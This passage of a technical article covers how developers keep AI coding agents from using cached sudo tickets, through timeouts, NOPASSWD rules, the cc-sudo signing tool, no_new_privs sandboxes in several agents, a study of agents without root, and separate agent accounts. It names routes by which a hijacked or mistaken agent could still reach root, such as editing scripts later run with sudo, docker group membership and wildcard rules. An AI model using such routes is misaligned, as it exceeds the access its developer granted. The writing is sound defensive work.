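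**Changing the timeout for some users or commands.** A line beginning `Defaults:dev` applies only to the user `dev`, and one beginning `Defaults!` applies only to certain commands. It may seem natural to set zero for dangerous commands and leave the rest alone, but an agent can reach the same program through a script or `sudo sh -c`, and sudo would then apply the timeout for the shell. The reverse is safer:

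```
Cmnd_Alias WEBRESTART = /usr/bin/systemctl restart nginx
Defaults             timestamp_timeout=0
Defaults!WEBRESTART  timestamp_timeout=5
```

Sudo applies command-specific settings after it identifies the command the user wants to run. Restarting the web server should therefore leave a ticket that covers further restarts for five minutes, while `sudo apt-get` still requires a fresh check.

**Narrow NOPASSWD rules.** An agent that often needs one harmless command can have a rule for it, and the rule can have an end date:

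```
dev ALL = (root) NOTAFTER=20261231235900Z NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart nginx
```

This rule lets `dev` restart one service without authentication until the end of 2026. It has to come after any general rule for the same user, because sudo applies the last matching rule.

Such rules often allow more than their author intended. If a rule names a program without arguments, the user may run it with any arguments. Wildcards in arguments also match spaces, so a rule that permits `cat /var/log/messages*` also permits `cat /var/log/messages /etc/shadow`, which prints the password hashes. Since sudo 1.9.10, an administrator can instead write a regular expression that excludes spaces. The `NOPASSWD` tag applies to all later commands in the same list unless `PASSWD` cancels it.

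A rule for a script in the developer's own directory is riskier, because the agent can edit the script. The administrator can put a SHA-2 digest (a fingerprint of the file's contents) in the rule, and sudo won't run the script if it has changed. According to the manual, someone with write access might still replace the file after the check but before the command starts. Moving the script to a directory that only root can change avoids the problem.

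Even a narrow `NOPASSWD` rule can fail an audit. Datadog's *Ensure Users Re-Authenticate for Privilege Escalation* prohibits `NOPASSWD` anywhere in the configuration. This is easy to check but somewhat too strict for developers who work with agents. A rule that allows one fixed restart command gives an agent much less access than a cached sudo ticket does, and it leaves the developer fewer prompts to read.

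The next table shows how each measure changes the five cases under "Which processes can use the developer's ticket", assuming the default ticket type.

| Measure | Case it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero timeout for everyone or for one user | All five | No ticket exists, and a new approval covers only one command |
| Zero timeout for one command | All five, for that command | That command always needs a fresh check |
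| `sudo -k` before the handover | Child process in the developer's terminal | "Yes" becomes "No" until someone authenticates there again |
| Separate terminal for the developer | Child process in the developer's terminal | The agent's terminal has no ticket from the developer's own commands |
| Timeout of 5 minutes instead of 15 | None | The same processes match, but an unused ticket expires sooner |
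| Narrow NOPASSWD rule | None | The named command runs in all five cases without a ticket |

Neither cancelling the ticket nor using a separate terminal stops the agent from getting a new ticket when the developer authenticates for one of its commands.

### cc-sudo: a signature for one command

None of these measures shows the developer what the next touch will approve. The macOS tool cc-sudo does. An agent calls `cc-sudo run --` followed by the command it wants, for example `dscacheutil -flushcache`, which clears the Mac's cache of network names. yasyf describes the main program, and a companion page, yasyf's *authkit*, covers the helper that shows the dialog. Together they work like this:

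1. cc-sudo passes the command and its arguments to a *verifier*, a program that belongs to root. A sudoers rule from the installation lets the verifier run as root.
2. The verifier creates a *nonce*, a random value for this request only.
3. The helper displays the command in a Touch ID dialog.
4. The user touches the reader, and the Secure Enclave signs the nonce together with a hash of the command.
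5. The verifier checks the signature against a public key that it has had since installation.
6. If the signature is valid, the verifier runs the arguments it hashed and returns the output to the agent.

The message that the Secure Enclave signs has this form:

```
nonce ‖ SHA-256( len(a1) a1 … len(ak) ak ‖ 0x00 ‖ host )
```

Here `‖` joins two pieces of data, `a1` to `ak` are the command's name and arguments, and `host` is the machine that made the request, or empty if the request is local. The length before each argument keeps different commands from producing the same input. Without it, the arguments `ab` and `c` would produce the same input as `a` and `bc`.

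An old signature can't be reused because its nonce doesn't match the new request. A signature for one command doesn't work for another because the hash would differ. The agent can't produce a signature itself because the Secure Enclave requires a fingerprint or the Mac's passcode to use the key. The agent also can't change the verifier, because root owns it. The helper is in Homebrew's directory, which a developer's programs can often modify, but the verifier checks the helper's code signature before relying on it.

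cc-sudo also reports refusals more clearly than ordinary Touch ID for sudo, where cancelling the dialog leads to a password prompt or a missing-terminal error. It returns code 103 if the user refuses and 104 if the check is unavailable, so the agent program can distinguish the two cases.

yasyf's claim that the approved arguments are the ones that run has limits. The signature covers the text of the command but not the files it names. If an agent requests `./deploy.sh` and something edits the script while the dialog is open, the signature remains valid and root runs the new version.

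Long commands are another weak point. The helper removes the middle of an overlong argument and marks how many characters it left out, so the developer might see only the beginning and end of a long `sh -c` command, the kind that most needs reading. The helper also prints the full hash, but hardly anyone will compare 64 hexadecimal digits by eye. When the marker appears, the developer has a good reason to refuse and ask the agent for shorter steps.

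cc-sudo doesn't turn off ordinary sudo or its tickets either, so it works best with a zero timeout.

These properties are claims by cc-sudo's developer, yasyf. The project is small, and no outside security review of it seems to be public. yasyf relies on the verifier, the touch and the nonce as the security boundary, and describes the helper's check on which program is calling it as extra protection, "not the boundary". The licence permits only noncommercial use, which rules out many workplaces.

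### Tools that keep root access available

Other tools for agents instead make one approval last longer. With AE-0's *sudo-me*, the developer enters the sudo password once, and a background service then runs as root. An agent sends it commands from any shell with `sudo-me run`. The service requires a secret token, stored in the file `~/.sudo-me`, and shuts down after a period without use.

Only the developer's account can read the token, but the agent and the developer's other programs run under that account, so any of them could send root commands while the service is running. This is close to a `global` sudo ticket that each use renews. sudo-me can ask the user to confirm each command, but this is optional. It protects the confirmation setting against silent changes by ordinary programs.

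*mcp-sudo* (Kamaru, 2026) stores the sudo password itself in an encrypted file. The program derives the encryption key from the machine's ID and the user's name. Other programs in the same account can normally read both, so the encryption mainly protects a copy of the file that ends up on another machine. Kamaru warns that the tool is "not a secrets manager".

With duylddev's *tsudo*, a person enters the password and gives the agent a temporary token. The tool prints and logs every command the agent runs with that token.

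| Tool | What the person approves | How long the approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| cc-sudo | Each command, which the dialog displays | One command |
| tsudo | A period of root access | 10 minutes by default |
| sudo-me without confirmation | A period of root access | Until the service has been idle for a set time |
| mcp-sudo | Storage of the password | Until someone deletes it |

These tools solve a real problem for agents without a terminal, and any of them may be good enough on a disposable virtual machine. On a developer's main computer, sudo-me without confirmation and mcp-sudo both give an agent broader access than the sudo ticket they substitute for. cncsmonster's *gsudo* (unrelated to the Windows tool of the same name) handles the missing terminal more safely by having the user confirm the request and enter the credentials in a graphical window.

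### If the user's account is already compromised

There is a serious argument that none of these checks is worth the trouble, because even a zero timeout only delays hostile software a little. A program running under the developer's account can change the shell's startup files, the developer's scripts and the settings that determine which program a typed command starts. It can then wait, without needing a ticket, until the developer next authenticates for a command of their own, and have something else run instead. The password prompt and the Touch ID dialog would look normal because neither displays the command.

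Such software may not need root anyway. Source code, SSH keys and browser sessions usually belong to the developer's own account, so an attacker who controls that account already has them. Qubes OS, an operating system that divides a user's work among virtual machines, has traditionally allowed sudo without a password inside them for this reason. Qubes OS's *Passwordless root access in qubes* preserves the original explanation that an attacker gains no direct benefit from becoming root, because the user account can already reach all the user's data. A forum thread, *WTF?! Passwordless Root Access in VMs?*, attributes this explanation to Joanna Rutkowska.

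But the second part of Rutkowska's argument doesn't apply to an ordinary laptop. In Qubes, changes to a virtual machine's system files disappear when it restarts. On a laptop they remain, so an attacker with root access could install software that survives a restart, and could also read other users' files or erase logs. The virtual machines in Qubes also provide separation that sudo can't. Alpert (2025) points out in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* that ordinary desktop systems weren't designed with strong boundaries between programs.

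The argument is right about determined malware, because a fresh check doesn't make a compromised account safe and is the wrong tool for that purpose. cc-sudo does somewhat better than plain sudo because its dialog shows the command that root will run, even if a tampered shell has replaced the command the developer typed. It still can't protect the files in the developer's account.

Most coding agents are not determined malware, though. An agent might mistake a database directory for a cache and delete it, or reinstall a system package to fix an error in its own code. It isn't trying to get past the developer, so it has no reason to tamper with a startup file before running `sudo rm` with the wrong path. If there is a valid ticket, the command deletes the directory right away, whereas a fresh check gives somebody a chance to stop it. If the prompt shows the path, they may notice the mistake.

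An agent following an attacker's instructions falls somewhere between the two. It can do anything the account permits, including changing a startup file. But the attacker has to get the model to take those extra steps, and the agent program's own checks may catch one of them. A fresh check therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't reliably prevent it.

The argument for fresh checks also depends on people reading the prompts. Alpert, who is wary of giving agents free rein, admits to usually approving a specific command when asked. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved even a clearly dangerous command. Asking for approval only for root commands should produce far fewer prompts than asking for everything an agent does, so people may read them more carefully.

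A zero timeout with a prompt that shows the command is worth the extra touches for a developer who mainly worries about an agent's mistakes. Someone who expects the agent to read hostile text needs a barrier that programs in the account can't change, such as a separate user account, a virtual machine or a sandbox.

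## Stopping the agent's commands from using sudo at all

On Linux, a process can permanently give up the ability to become root through sudo by setting a flag called no_new_privs, which every process it starts afterwards inherits. Some coding agents run commands in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that sets this flag or has a similar rule. Sudo then fails even if the developer has a valid ticket, but it works if someone lets the command run outside the sandbox.

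### What the flag does

The no-new-privileges flag stops the setuid bit from giving sudo root's rights. Once the flag is set, starting a program can't let a process do anything it couldn't do before, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*.

Suppose a developer has a valid ticket for `pts/3`, and an agent shell in the same session has the flag. The agent runs `sudo apt-get install libpq-dev`:

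1. The shell creates a child process, which inherits the flag.
2. The child executes the sudo file. The kernel ignores the setuid bit, so the effective user ID stays 1000.
3. Sudo finds that it isn't running as root and exits with an error that names the flag.

Sudo exits before it looks for a ticket or calls PAM, so the fingerprint reader doesn't start. Without root's rights, sudo couldn't open the ticket file anyway. A NOPASSWD rule doesn't prevent the exit. The agent also can't cancel a ticket with `sudo -k`, so the developer has to do that in another terminal.

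Every child process inherits the flag, so an agent can't get sudo back just by opening another shell. The flag also stays set when a process executes another program, and no process can unset it.

Many sandboxes use *seccomp*, a kernel feature that filters the system calls a process may make. These filters carry over to new programs, so without the flag requirement, an ordinary user could run sudo under a filter that made it malfunction while it had root's rights. To prevent this, the kernel lets an unprivileged process install a filter only if it has the flag. A sandbox that uses seccomp will therefore usually block sudo, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

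The flag doesn't take away rights a process already has, so a root shell that sets it is still a root shell. It also covers only the process that set it and that process's descendants. When Visual Studio Code's agent types into a terminal that the developer opened earlier, sudo works as usual unless something else set the flag for that shell.

A developer can check any shell on Linux with this command:

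```
grep NoNewPrivs /proc/self/status
```

It prints 1 if the flag is on and 0 if it isn't. The field has existed since Linux 4.10, according to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS* (2026).

### When the flag blocks the developer

In April 2026, a Cursor user on Ubuntu 22.04 found that every sudo command failed in the editor's terminal panel, although the same commands worked in a terminal program outside the editor. The user had opened the panel's terminal by hand, and no agent was involved. The error message mentioned the no_new_privs flag.

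Cursor's staff suspected a known problem in Visual Studio Code, on which Cursor is based. When the editor relaunches, for example after an update, the new process can have the flag and pass it to every terminal it opens. They suggested quitting the editor completely and restarting it from a shell. The user had already tried the "reload window" command without success, but sudo worked after a reboot.

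The explanation fits what the user saw. Reloading a window probably leaves the editor's main process running, and that process can't drop the flag. A reboot starts a new process. But nobody in the thread checked the flag before and after a reboot, so this cause is likely but not certain.

NixOS users can get the same error from one Visual Studio Code package, which by design runs the whole editor inside a wrapper. A reply in *`sudo` does not work from within vscode-fhs* says such wrappers seem to set the flag. The advice there is to run root commands in a terminal that the editor didn't start.

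### Codex

OpenAI's Codex turns its sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual settings for a folder under version control let the agent read files, edit the project and run commands there without asking, but require approval for writing elsewhere or using the network.

On Linux, Codex builds the sandbox with seccomp and *bubblewrap*, a program that gives a process its own restricted view of the file system. The helper program that starts each command also sets no_new_privs, according to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*. This is deliberate. In January 2026, the developers moved this step ahead of the other restrictions, according to an older copy of OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*. They also have an automated test that checks the flag by reading the same `NoNewPrivs` field as the command above, according to OpenAI's *linux-sandbox*.

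Some commands still run outside the sandbox:

- The agent can ask to run a command without the sandbox. The user decides by default, but a setting can pass eligible requests to a reviewer model.
- A rule can let all commands with a certain beginning run outside the sandbox, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains.
- Full access mode turns the sandbox off for everything.

OpenAI also suggests full access for some Docker containers where the sandbox can't start. The container then has to provide the isolation, and whether the agent can use sudo there depends on the container's setup.

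### Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, but users can turn it on with the `/sandbox` command or in the settings. It covers shell commands and the processes they start on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows). It doesn't cover commands run directly in Windows.

On Linux, Claude Code also uses bubblewrap, which sets no_new_privs for the programs it starts, so sudo should fail there as it does in Codex. Anthropic doesn't mention the flag in its guide to the sandbox.

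A developer can easily think the sandbox is on when it isn't, because Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if a required program such as bubblewrap is missing. The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead. Even with bubblewrap installed, the default security policy on Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops it from isolating commands until an administrator adds an exception.

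Hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points) and local tool servers run with the user's full access even when the sandbox is on, so a hook that calls sudo can use a matching ticket. A command that matches the `excludedCommands` setting can too, because it runs outside the sandbox.

### Cursor

Cursor announced its macOS sandbox with version 2.0 to run commands automatically without network access. Users who wanted to approve every action could choose "Ask Every Time", according to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*. On Linux, the sandbox uses seccomp and Landlock, a kernel feature that limits access to files, as Plushcap's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* summarises. Because of the kernel's rule about seccomp, the Linux sandbox almost certainly sets no_new_privs.

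But Cursor may never try a sudo command in the sandbox. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists privileged operations among the commands that can't run there, which Cursor sends to a classifier. If the classifier blocks a command and the agent still considers it sensible, Cursor asks the user. If a command starts in the sandbox but fails because of a restriction, it can run again outside the sandbox after the classifier reviews it.

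For sudo, then, Cursor relies more on the classifier than on the sandbox. Cursor warns that the classifier's review is not a security boundary and can allow a command the user would have blocked.

### Sudo under Seatbelt on macOS

macOS doesn't have no_new_privs. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all use *Seatbelt*, the sandbox system built into macOS, which applies a list of rules to a process and its children. Seatbelt normally refuses to start a setuid program unless the rules exempt it, and sudo is one. The result should be the same as on Linux: no ticket lookup and no Touch ID dialog.

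But none of the three companies documents this for sudo, so it is worth testing. A developer can ask the agent to run `sudo -n true` in the sandbox and refuse any offer to retry outside it. If the error is "Operation not permitted", Seatbelt probably stopped sudo from starting. If it is "A password is required", sudo started and only lacked a valid ticket, so the sandbox isn't blocking it.

### Codex on Windows

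Windows has no single feature that does what bubblewrap or Seatbelt does, so OpenAI built its own sandbox. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes two versions. The "unelevated" version runs commands under the developer's account with a restricted token, which allows writing only in chosen folders. The "elevated" version, which Wiesen calls the current design, runs them under one of two local accounts that Codex creates during setup. One of the two has no network access.

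Setup needs administrator rights once, but the agent's later commands run without them. Sudo for Windows also has no ticket for those commands to inherit. In the elevated version, UAC would probably prompt for an administrator's credentials if a command requested elevation, because the command no longer runs under the developer's account. Wiesen doesn't discuss this case.

### When a command leaves the sandbox

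Suppose a developer on Linux restarts a web server with sudo at 10:00. At 10:05, the agent tries to install a package with sudo in the sandbox and fails. The agent asks to run the command outside the sandbox, and the developer agrees.

The agent program restarts the command without the flag, so sudo gets root privileges and checks for a ticket as usual. If the command runs in the developer's terminal session, the ticket from 10:00 covers it, and the package installs without a fingerprint. If the command has its own session, sudo requires authentication. The developer may have seen the request as one for permission to use the network or write to a system folder, but when a ticket matches, granting it is also the only approval required before the command runs as root.

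In Claude Code, the permission mode determines who approves such a retry:

| Permission mode | Who approves the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of file edits | The user, in a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)" |
| Auto | A classifier |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody; the command runs |
| Don't ask | Nobody; Claude Code refuses |

Auto is the default for interactive terminal sessions, so a developer who turns on the sandbox and changes nothing else leaves this decision to a model. An existing permission rule can bypass the model's check. If the developer has allowed all commands that begin with `sudo apt-get`, that rule also approves the retry.

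These settings keep sudo blocked for the agent's shell commands, provided that `excludedCommands` doesn't let any of them out:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The last line turns off the retry. In Codex, `--sandbox workspace-write --ask-for-approval never` has a similar effect because the agent can't ask to leave the sandbox, though any rule that allows certain commands to run outside it still applies. With either configuration, developers have to run any sudo commands themselves. Those who want to keep the retry can run `sudo -k` in their own terminal before approving it, or set sudo's timeout to zero, so that sudo authenticates them again.

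### What agents lose without root

Blocking sudo makes some work harder, because agents often install software as root. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much harder. The researchers, from the company Accomplish AI, tested twelve combinations of a model and an agent program, including Codex, Claude Code and Grok Build. Each combination attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of problems to solve on the command line, three times at each of three levels of restriction:

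| | Open | Non-root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's account | Root | Ordinary user without sudo rights | Ordinary user without sudo rights |
| no_new_privs | No | No | Yes |
| Network | Open | Open | 205 permitted domains, plus the agent's own service |
| Files | Writable | No added limits | Read-only outside the project and some working folders |

Seven tasks turned out to be impossible at the strict level. Six of them explicitly required writing to a protected location, such as `/usr/local/bin`, and the seventh needed a file from a blocked website. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 could still be solved, in 32 cases by writing a new solution themselves. The results for those 82 tasks, over all twelve combinations, were:

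| Outcome (% of runs) | Open | Non-root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

The strict level lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points, but that loss wasn't due to blocking sudo alone, because the network and file limits changed at the same time. The non-root level, which left network and file access open, lowered the rate by 5.6 points, so losing root seems to matter more than the other restrictions combined. The no_new_privs flag probably added little, because agents at the non-root level already had no way to use sudo.

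Even the 5.6-point difference only roughly measures how much blocking sudo would hinder an agent on a developer's laptop. At the open level, the study's agents always ran as root, whereas an agent on a laptop normally runs as the developer and uses sudo occasionally. The study's agents also had nobody to ask for help, but a developer can install a missing package in a minute and let the agent continue.

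Results varied widely around the average. From the open to the strict level, Grok 4.5 in Grok Build lost 2.4 points on the 82 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code lost 13.5. Four of the twelve combinations did slightly better at the strict level than at the non-root level. With only three attempts per task, this is more likely due to chance than to the extra limits.

The type of task mattered too. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the strict rules, the success rate hardly changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. For many of these tasks, the standard solution installed system packages or started services as root. Developers whose agents mostly edit code and run tests can therefore expect few extra failures, but those who use agents to set up machines will notice more.

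Agents without root also cost more to run. For two of the tasks, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex 100 times each at the open and strict levels, and the median cost roughly tripled from open to strict on both tasks. Almost all of the extra cost came from building tools from source or finding substitute data after the usual route had failed. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one through an error. Telling an agent at the start that it has no root access and should ask for the packages it needs might save some of this effort, though the study didn't test that.

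### A separate account for the agent

A developer can get close to the non-root level without a sandbox by giving the agent its own account with no entry in the sudoers file. Suppose the developer's user ID is 1000 and the agent's is 1001. When the agent calls sudo, sudo looks for tickets in the file for the real user ID, 1001. The developer's ticket is in a different file, so the agent can't use it, even if both work in the same terminal and the ticket type is `global`. Authenticating wouldn't help the agent either, because no rule permits the command.

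An accidental touch on the fingerprint reader is also less of a risk, because the agent's account normally has no enrolled fingerprints.

Unlike a zero timeout, the account also stops the agent from changing the developer's startup files, unless the developer has given it write access to them. If the agent regularly needs one harmless root command, the administrator can write a narrow NOPASSWD rule for the agent's account alone, so the developer's other programs don't get the same exemption.

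This works only if the agent program runs under the new account. An agent inside the developer's code editor still runs as the developer, and so does any command it types into the developer's shell.

The main drawback of giving the agent its own account is restricted access to files. The agent needs permission to read and write the project, usually through a shared group, and the files it creates belong to its own account. It also can't use the developer's Git settings, SSH keys or installed tools if they are in a private home directory. The agent can't leak SSH keys it can't read, but builds and tests may fail until somebody fixes the permissions.

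OpenAI had this problem with its Windows sandbox. Windows users can't normally read each other's profile folders, so the new accounts couldn't open many of the developer's files. Wiesen describes an extra setup step that gives the accounts read access to the developer's profile and several system folders, and runs in the background because it can be slow. This access makes the agent much more useful but removes some of the privacy a separate account would provide.

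If the agent and the developer share a project, the agent can still gain root access by editing a script that the developer later runs with sudo, so the developer has to review the script first. Blocking sudo also doesn't keep the agent from gaining root access if its account has other rights equivalent to root, such as membership of the `docker` group.
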